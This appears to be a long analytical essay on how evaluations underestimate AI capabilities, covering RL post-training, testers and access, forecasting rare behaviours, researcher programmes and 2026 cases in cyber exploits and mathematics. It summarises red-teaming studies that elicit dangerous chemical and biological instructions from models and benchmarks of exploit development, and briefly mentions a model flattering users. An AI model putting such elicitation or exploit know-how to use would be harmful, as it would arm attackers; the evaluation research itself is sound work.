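Yue and colleagues used standard tests of mathematics and programming, on which base models do well if they get enough attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that such tests leave reinforcement learning little to add. They built a task that could not have appeared in pretraining data. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters 25 functions that alter a string of letters, each with a meaningless name. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that applied two of these functions in a row, with feedback only on whether its final answer was right.

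The model improved on chains longer than any it had practised and on functions left out of the second stage. Its accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 per cent on chains of three and from 1 to 15 per cent on chains of four. After reinforcement learning on single functions, accuracy on both lengths stayed near zero. The base model had failed the hard problems even with many attempts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that other studies have missed such gains by averaging over easy and hard problems.

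*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar result on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model found short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts beforehand.

Longer training also seems to help. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training to better-formatted answers, but finds a modest improvement in reasoning when training continues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which long, carefully controlled training let models solve problems they previously could not.

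Some attempts to repeat this have failed. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that even when a model knew the separate steps, reinforcement learning extended its ability to chain them together only if earlier fine-tuning had included some short chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero.

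The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed occasionally. Usually, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If they all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and makes eight per group will have a success in fewer than one group in a hundred.

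Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this on three small models. Each had learned two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly. Some copies had also seen 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. All then went through the same reinforcement learning:

| Model | Combined examples seen | Solved within 64 attempts, before | Solved in one attempt, before | Solved in one attempt, after |
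|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |

Gemma could solve a few problems of this kind before training, so its improvement doesn't prove that training can create an ability from nothing. The untrained model failed all 9,600 attempts at the 150 test problems, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a test of 150 problems would show no successes about 64 per cent of the time. The two Qwen models also scored zero, and they learned nothing. A pass@*k* of zero therefore can't distinguish a very rare ability from a missing one, and that difference determined what training could do.

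*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily, and only when the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

Yue and colleagues have good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problem mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. Yuan and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues have good evidence that it can also combine known skills into procedures the base model almost never produced, though mainly with small models and artificial tasks. Whether such a procedure counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning teaching a model a basic skill it completely lacked.

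Training on a stronger model's solutions can add abilities that a model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's reasoning beat its base at every number of attempts they tried. Cai and colleagues used far fewer examples. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that their model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 on three other tests rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Sixty examples are few enough to suggest elicitation, but the models went on to solve problems they had failed 256 times, which suggests teaching.

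### Better models from equally good base models

Another way to estimate how much post-training adds is to compare released models whose base models predict text equally well. OpenAI had proposed slowing AI development by setting a minimum pretraining loss, and critics replied that models would keep improving under such a limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) measured how much. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data.

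For capability he used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He then fitted the equation

$$\text{score}=a+b\times\text{loss}+c\times\text{release date}.$$

The coefficient *c* is the difference in score between two models released a year apart whose base models have the same loss. It was 6.9 points (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

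The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code instead of web text. But the sample is only 19 models, and estimates from a single company's models varied more. Release date also reflects everything that changed over those 18 months. Newer models may have had better post-training, spent longer reasoning before they answered, or learned from pretraining text that helped on benchmarks without lowering the loss. The regression can't separate these effects, and it doesn't follow one base model through successive rounds of post-training.

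Ivanov is unsure whether the 52 per cent figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on loss left post-training as the only way to improve them. The companies would then presumably put more effort into post-training, and the figure could turn out too low.

### How far release-day tests fall short

Davidson and colleagues treat a developer's test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release.

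The gap is probably smaller for techniques that everyone knows. Reasoning models now write out their steps unprompted, so a tester can see the kind of gain that Kojima and colleagues measured without having to find the right five-word prompt. A careful test still misses gains from techniques that nobody has invented yet or thought to try on that task.

Ivanov's estimate gives a rough idea of the size of that remainder. If it applied to a single base model, a year of advances in post-training and reasoning would improve the model about as much as the open-weight frontier improves in six months (the range is four to nine). On average, a release-day score would go out of date quite slowly. But an average over many benchmarks is a poor guide to any one dangerous ability, because gains vary so much between tasks. The same phrase that raised the score on MultiArith by 61 points lowered the score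 on a test of common sense by 4.

The resources needed to close the gap also vary. Any customer can try a new prompt, and someone who can fine-tune the model may need only a few examples. The gains in Ivanov's data came from developers who could put a base model through a full new round of post-training.

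## How the number of testers and their kind of access affect what is found

Users worked out how to make GPT-3 reason step by step about a month after OpenAI opened its API. They need not have been cleverer than OpenAI's staff, because there were far more of them. Call it a trial when one person tries one idea on a model, and suppose that a trial reveals a certain ability with probability *q*. As with repeated attempts by one model, *n* independent trials reveal it at least once with probability

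$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If an ability shows up in one trial in 100,000, a company that runs a thousand trials before release has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, while customers who run a million trials have a 99.995 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it takes about 300,000 trials.

Testers who run 1,000 trials have about a 5 per cent chance of missing an ability that appears, on average, in 3 of every 1,000. If customers then ran a million trials, the ability would appear about 3,000 times.

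### Similar testers and different ones

Real trials are not independent, because people with the same training tend to try the same things. Suppose there are 100 kinds of tester, and only one kind ever thinks of an approach that works. For that kind, one trial in 1,000 succeeds. Averaged over all testers, the chance per trial is still one in 100,000, but it now matters a great deal who runs the trials:

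| Number of trials | All by one kind of tester, picked at random | Spread evenly over all 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 99.995% |

Variety among testers hardly helps with a thousand trials, but it is almost all that matters with a million, since a company that hired the wrong kind of tester gains nothing by hiring more of them. The chess case was somewhat similar, because the breakthrough came with a different kind of prompt.

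Someone must also recognise the result. If only one person in ten would notice the ability, the chance of discovering it in each trial falls to one in a million, and the chance over a million independent trials is 63 per cent instead of nearly 100. Chatbots make this problem worse because their answers, unlike most social media posts, are private, so other people can't look through them for something the user missed.

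### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can't run as many trials as its customers will, but it may be able to estimate what they will find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for behaviour the developer is already worried about. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

They start from the fact that a failed trial still contains information. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that one answer to a query shows the behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers, or for a specific answer can calculate it from the model's token probabilities. If query *i* has elicitation probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* queries is

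$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every trial is equally likely to succeed. Often a few unusually effective queries account for most of the risk, so the developer needs to estimate from, say, 1,000 queries how effective the best of 100,000 will be. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this kind of problem. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

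Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and fit a line to them. The line implies that −log *p* for the best query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

| Number of queries | −log *p* of the best query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
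| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

In the test, the best query works about once in 55 attempts, so a tester could easily miss it. With a hundred times as many queries, some user should find one that works more than a third of the time.

The team tried this on requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the results from all the queries and not just the most successful ones, gave forecasts that were too low in 72 per cent of cases.

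Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

The method can also help a developer choose between many weak testers and a few strong ones. Jones and colleagues compared queries written by a small, cheap model with queries written by a larger one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts were right about the better use of a fixed budget 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often. When one option was more than 100 times as effective as the other, the forecasts' accuracy rose to 79 per cent.

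I trust these forecasts much more for a larger number of queries than for a wider variety of them. The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. In the experiments on dangerous substances they did, because one model wrote them all from a standard instruction, which corresponds to the middle column of the table of testers. Real users change their approach when something fails, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study this. The tester also has to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought of.

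### What each kind of access adds

Everything so far assumes that testers can only send prompts. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what else a developer could allow. The table combines their lists:

| Access | What a tester can do | What it can reveal |
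|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | Abilities that some prompt brings out |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model was to answer differently | Abilities too rare to appear in a small sample |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Abilities that prompts don't reach, or that the developer tried to train away |
| Internal activations | Read and alter the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | Knowledge that doesn't show in the answer |
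| Full weights | Do all of this on a private copy that never changes | Anything the tester has the skill and computing power to find |
| Training data and records | Search the text and read the developer's own test results | Whether an ability should have surprised anyone |
| Model families | Compare related models of different sizes | Whether an ability came with scale |

More queries can't make up for some of these. For example, no number of prompts would have shown whether PaLM's training data contained Bengali translations.

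Casper and colleagues also hope that internal access can help show that a model lacks an ability, which failed prompts can't do. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of balanced answers. It would not be conclusive, because someone might still build a better classifier, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

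*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends plain queries.

The 2024 paper argues that they are the minimum an auditor should have, because they show how the system would behave in practice. An ability that appears only after fine-tuning may never matter to customers who can't fine-tune. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that people who write prompts by hand are still among the most effective attackers of language models. Deeper access is most justified for abilities that developers have trained a model to hide, since other researchers have brought these back with a small number of examples.

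Outsiders have mostly had to choose between querying the best models and looking inside weaker ones. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety in April 2023. Of the 37 by company researchers, 26 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built. Only 1 of the 18 academic papers did, while 10 used models with downloadable weights. The sample overstates the companies' share of the field because the search began with the publications of five AI organisations, but the contrast between the two groups is still large.

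They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all of them academics, said access had determined which projects they took on. Seven brought up emergent abilities as a subject that needs the largest models. One said the group he or she worked in had studied behaviour that small models didn't show, and that the best downloadable models were "maybe borderline viable".

Missing information about a model can also lead researchers to explain its behaviour wrongly. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

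Outsiders could in principle train their own large models, but they would lag behind the companies with the most computing power. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of performance and also lets the biggest spenders go further. In their model, the companies with the most computing power therefore keep encountering new abilities first.

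### Barriers to outside researchers

Researchers can have their accounts suspended even if they only query a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven companies and found that their terms of service forbade most research into sensitive flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. The lost subscriptions came to hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

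Longpre and colleagues describe effects that would weaken a search in every way included in the formula. Some researchers stay away, so there are fewer trials. Many wait to see what others can do without being penalised and then copy their methods, which makes the trials more alike. Some tell only a few close contacts what they found. The companies' own researcher programmes may not add much variety, because people had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

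This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors say that it leaves out anyone the rules put off altogether, so it can't show how much research was lost.

They ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows rules on reporting flaws, which usually means keeping the flaws confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, or the company could run an open appeals process. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends an access programme with an independent mediator.

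The proposal had some effect. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft. Anthropic later began paying people who found new ways around its models' safeguards in high-risk areas such as biological weapons. But the paper found no major developer offering comprehensive protection.

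### Researcher programmes in 2026

The main programmes in 2026 made queries cheaper for outside researchers but did not expand what they could do. In May, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants received $1,000 of API credit for research on AI safety. They did not get unreleased models, fine-tuning or an exemption from the usage policy. Exemptions were open only to researchers already working closely with an Anthropic employee, the sort of favouritism that Longpre and colleagues had complained about. Anthropic was receiving thousands of applications a month.

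In August, OpenAI offered up to $1,000 of credit on similar terms and reviewed applications four times a year. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, only people at universities, research organisations and nonprofits could apply, and a researcher who lost an account over safety work had no recourse except to appeal.

A much larger scheme began in July 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises free use of its best public models to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected universities through 2027, starting with 10,000. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that the scheme doesn't provide the weights and training data that people who study AI have asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic say that withholding weights helps prevent misuse.

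The scheme could still lead to discoveries, because specialists from many fields will try different things and can recognise a good answer in their own subject. But it probably won't add many trials. OpenAI says that 1.3 million people a week already use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, so 100,000 more would be an increase of at most 8 per cent, and many of the 100,000 presumably use it already.

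The public cannot test some models. OpenAI's *Request access* limits GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable model for life sciences research, to institutions it has approved. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns that the gap between what employees and outsiders can use may grow, and argues that safety researchers should make closing it one of their top priorities.

Developers could give deeper access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analysis on the company's servers, or letting them develop it on a mock model and submit it to run on the real one. Auditors could also work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. These arrangements would help a few specialists look more deeply, but they would not replace a large and varied group of testers.

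### Machines as testers

A language model can write test questions far faster than people can. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model, which they call the scientist, to find out what another could do. The scientist model receives a sample of earlier tasks from an archive and writes a new one, along with a program or instructions for marking the answers. It then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The model under test attempts each remaining task several times, and the results are added to the archive.

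With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online, but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. Each task cost about 10 cents to create, so $1,000 would pay for about 10,000 tasks. That many tasks would give a 10 per cent chance of finding an ability that shows up once in 100,000 independent trials.

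Lu and colleagues paid people to check the results. These reviewers judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid, and their marks mostly agreed with the automatic ones, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The automatic marking was slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on the tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult, which is where a surprising new ability is most likely to appear.

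One of the successes the paper highlights has this problem. The task was to describe a solid object from three views. On a plain reading, the object is 7 units tall in the front view and 5 in the side view, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid, and the paper presents this answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the automatic search from different random starting points, they got much the same collection of tasks. They treat this as a sign that the method is stable, but it also means that extra runs add little variety, as with extra testers of the same kind. Changing the scientist model made more difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that role, the search produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups, which covered most of the same ground but added stranger subjects, such as a language for a species that communicates by echolocation.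 The researchers recommend using several scientist models together and using the method to supplement existing safety tests.

A task can be new to the archive without revealing an ability that is new to the developer, and the paper doesn't measure how often the tasks revealed one. The researchers also didn't compare the method with a human crowd. Every task was a single question and answer in text, so the search could not have found an ability that needs tools or a long conversation.

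Newer systems search more deliberately. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides a limited budget between exploring new areas and looking more closely around failures already found, then groups the failures into recurring patterns. It requires test cases whose answers a computer can verify, which should reduce marking errors. However, it looks for weaknesses, not unexpected strengths. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) keeps the scientist model and instructs it to write tasks that could reveal "surprising capabilities or failures".

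How well such systems explore is uncertain. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tested AI systems in two invented worlds, where they could not rely on what they had learned in training. One was a programming language with 31 rules or features to discover, and the other was a system of logic with 24. The systems explored unreliably, and a system's rank in one world only weakly predicted its rank in the other, with a correlation of 0.35. The benchmark doesn't test how well one model can examine another. But if the same holds there, a developer can't rely on one automatic tester for everything and will need a varied group of them, for much the same reason that it needs a varied group of people.

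## Two cases from 2026: computer security and mathematics

In 2026 AI companies reported two big jumps in what their models could do. Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Both cases raise the questions of whether older models could have done as well if people had searched harder, and whether the new models still do better when everyone searches in the same way.

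### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but chose not to release it to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, so it offered the model only to selected technology and security firms. The scheme, called Project Glasswing, gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations up to $100 million of free use so that they could fix their own software before similar models became widely available.

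Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model in these skills. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's security team, which called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks at all. That is a stronger claim, because a model can learn a lot about security from ordinary programming work, such as repairing a program that crashes.

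In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. People had often confused the two skills. Scale, or at least a better model, explains exploit development much better than it explains finding flaws.

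### Turning flaws into attacks

Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned 1 per cent of the flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos Preview managed 72 per cent, according to Anthropic figures repeated in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public benchmark was hard enough to measure this skill when Anthropic announced the model. Two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared within weeks, and Anthropic updated its own test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The table also includes a result from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

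| Test | Measure | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in a browser component | Flaws that gave full control of the component | 21 | 0 for every other model in the same software |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Working exploits within two hours | 157 | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| Smart contracts, 12 cases | Simulated money taken | $35 million | $20 million (next best model) |
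| AISI's simulated company network, 32 steps | Average steps completed | 22 | 16 (Opus 4.6) |

ExploitBench nearly holds the search fixed, since every model in the comparison ran in the same software with a limit of 300 turns. It also gives partial credit for 16 intermediate steps, so all-or-nothing marking can't account for the gap. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards got any further, and only Mythos Preview reliably got past the component's main defence. A tester using partial credit would have seen some progress before April, but hardly enough to predict 21 complete successes. Better software around an older model helped much less. The only model besides Mythos Preview to gain full control did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, with proprietary scaffolding.

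The jump was part of a longer trend in AISI's results. AISI has tested models' security skills since 2023, and two years before Mythos Preview the best ones could barely finish beginners' tasks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time. It was also the first model to get through the simulated network from start to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same job would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI thinks the model would have done better with more than the 100 million tokens allowed per attempt, because it was still improving at that limit.

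Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending the trend would have expected a model this good around November 2026. The ability was therefore reasonable to expect, and the surprise was mainly how early it came.

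### Finding the flaws in the first place

Project Glasswing changed both the model and the amount of searching, so its results don't separate their effects. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. Mythos Preview may have been much better at finding flaws than its predecessors, but the organisations may also have found more because they suddenly had a great deal of money to spend on looking.

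The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This is only one program, but a better model should stand out on code that older tools have already searched. Mozilla was more impressed and rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

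Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a rival system, tested small models that anyone can download. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that the models recovered much of Anthropic's analysis of the flaws it had chosen to showcase. He concludes that finding flaws depends more on the system around a model than on the model itself. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes his argument that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will beat a brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

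Critics in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had isolated the relevant code first, which they compared to telling a needle from a single straw. The small models recognised the flaw in 18 of 18 cases, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 cases where there was none. If a program had 10,000 pieces of code and one contained a flaw, models with that error rate would find it but also raise about 6,700 false alarms.

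Mythos Preview may be better at discovering flaws because it is better at telling real ones from false ones. Epoch AI thinks the model raised fewer false alarms partly because it could build an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw was real.

In the exchange *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort answered that people were confusing his toy experiments with AISLE's real system, which searches whole programs. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counts three publicly recorded flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD, an operating system that Anthropic had used as a showcase. This comparison is fairer, though it comes from a competitor and doesn't control for money or human effort. Even so, it makes it hard to argue that only a model like Mythos Preview could have found such flaws. The Decoder notes that Fort's report and another that used public models both leave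 open whether Mythos Preview is better at building exploits.

### General improvement or special training

With the search held constant, Mythos Preview could do something Opus 4.6 mostly couldn't. This comparison doesn't show where the ability came from, because the models may differ in size, data and post-training.

A rival explanation to Anthropic's is that the company trained the model on security tasks by reinforcement learning, which would make the description "not explicitly trained" somewhat misleading. The evidence for this is circumstantial. A computer can easily check whether an attack has worked, there is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and Anthropic already had suitable test environments from its safety work. The gains also seem to have been larger in security than in most other areas, as one would expect from targeted training.

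If the rival account is right, the case would also fit the access explanation better. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Other base models might then have the same latent ability, and their developers could bring it out without building a model as large as Mythos Preview.

The best public evidence against the rival account is that Mythos Preview improved broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic figures that put the model 5.8 points above the trend on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead in general ability, compared with seven in security. If special training had produced the whole jump, the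 model's general score should have been close to the trend, as the later Opus 4.7's was. But the two indices aren't strictly comparable, and heavy training on programming could have raised both.

On 30 April the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone and that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos Preview. Some people took this as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI instead attributes the disagreement to the tests. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing members received in April, and on several benchmarks both companies' models were already near the maximum score.

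AISI later tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and a second network in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 could be chance. If two models each succeed 45 per cent of the time and are tested ten times, their results will differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The result on the second network is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that network before.

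On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had therefore matched part of the jump within weeks, so at least that part didn't depend on anything unique to Anthropic. This could be because general progress also improves security skills, or because both companies had trained their models on the same obvious task.

### What the restricted release kept outsiders from testing

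To measure how much Mythos Preview itself mattered, someone would have to run it and older models on the same undiscovered flaws, with the same time, money and tools. Outsiders could run only the older models. Even ExploitBench relied on Anthropic to run the Claude models, then verified the transcripts Anthropic provided.

AISI and the Glasswing members did have access, and much of the useful evidence comes from them. But most members were trying to protect their own software. A company that has just found fifty flaws has little reason to spend money checking whether an older model would have found them too.

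The problem remained after the public release in June. Anthropic released a stronger model, Mythos 5, together with Fable 5, which has safety filters. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on most tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where the filters intervene. If the filters block security work, customers could test nearly all of the new generation's abilities except the one in dispute.

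An outsider would need to see the training records to find out whether Anthropic trained the model on security tasks, since more queries would not settle that either.

### A year of open problems at OpenAI

OpenAI's experience with mathematics looks more like an experiment. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, relates one of his examples in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When the base model's log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, fell to about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the staff's chat threads.

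The researchers had good reason to want the earlier models to succeed, and they presumably knew as much as anyone about prompting them. If better prompts had been the main thing missing, solutions should have appeared gradually over the year as the staff improved their methods. Instead, they came close together after a change of base model, which favours the scale explanation.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of its own code. A base model can improve at predicting code through better data or training methods as well as through size. The episode therefore fits Du and colleagues' idea that abilities appear when the loss is low enough, but is weaker evidence of how large a model has to be.

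The scale of the results became public on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved this for any bound below 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways.

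### Whether OpenAI simply tried harder

More effort per problem probably doesn't explain October's results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues point out that this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents OpenAI had used before. If the failed attempts took just as long, including them raises the figure to about 32 hours for each problem in OpenAI's collection, which is still modest. The theorem about the zeta function is an exception, because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

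OpenAI tried many more problems, which must account for some of the increase in solutions. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that ten solutions announced in August had come from about 500 attempted problems, a success rate of 2 per cent. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have produced about 80 solutions, but OpenAI reported 372.

But nobody knows whether the lists were equally hard. Leech and colleagues mention another OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45 per cent, so the reported rates went from 2 to 45 to 9 per cent within a few months. The models surely did not get better and then much worse, so the choice of problems can evidently change the rate by a large factor. OpenAI has published its prompts for only ten of the October results. To hold the search fixed properly, it would have to give each successive model the same list of problems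 and report the failures as well.

### Post-training and the missing controls

Post-training is harder to dismiss as a confounder, because a company that upgrades its base model usually changes the later training too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. He attributes nearly all the progress in that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Ivanov's results for models with downloadable weights are consistent with this.

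Post-training can evidently improve a model a lot, but that doesn't explain why the solutions arrived so suddenly. They may well have depended on both the new base model and its post-training, because reinforcement learning needs a model to succeed occasionally before it can strengthen what worked. OpenAI could test this by applying its newest post-training to an older base model and asking that model and the new one the same questions.

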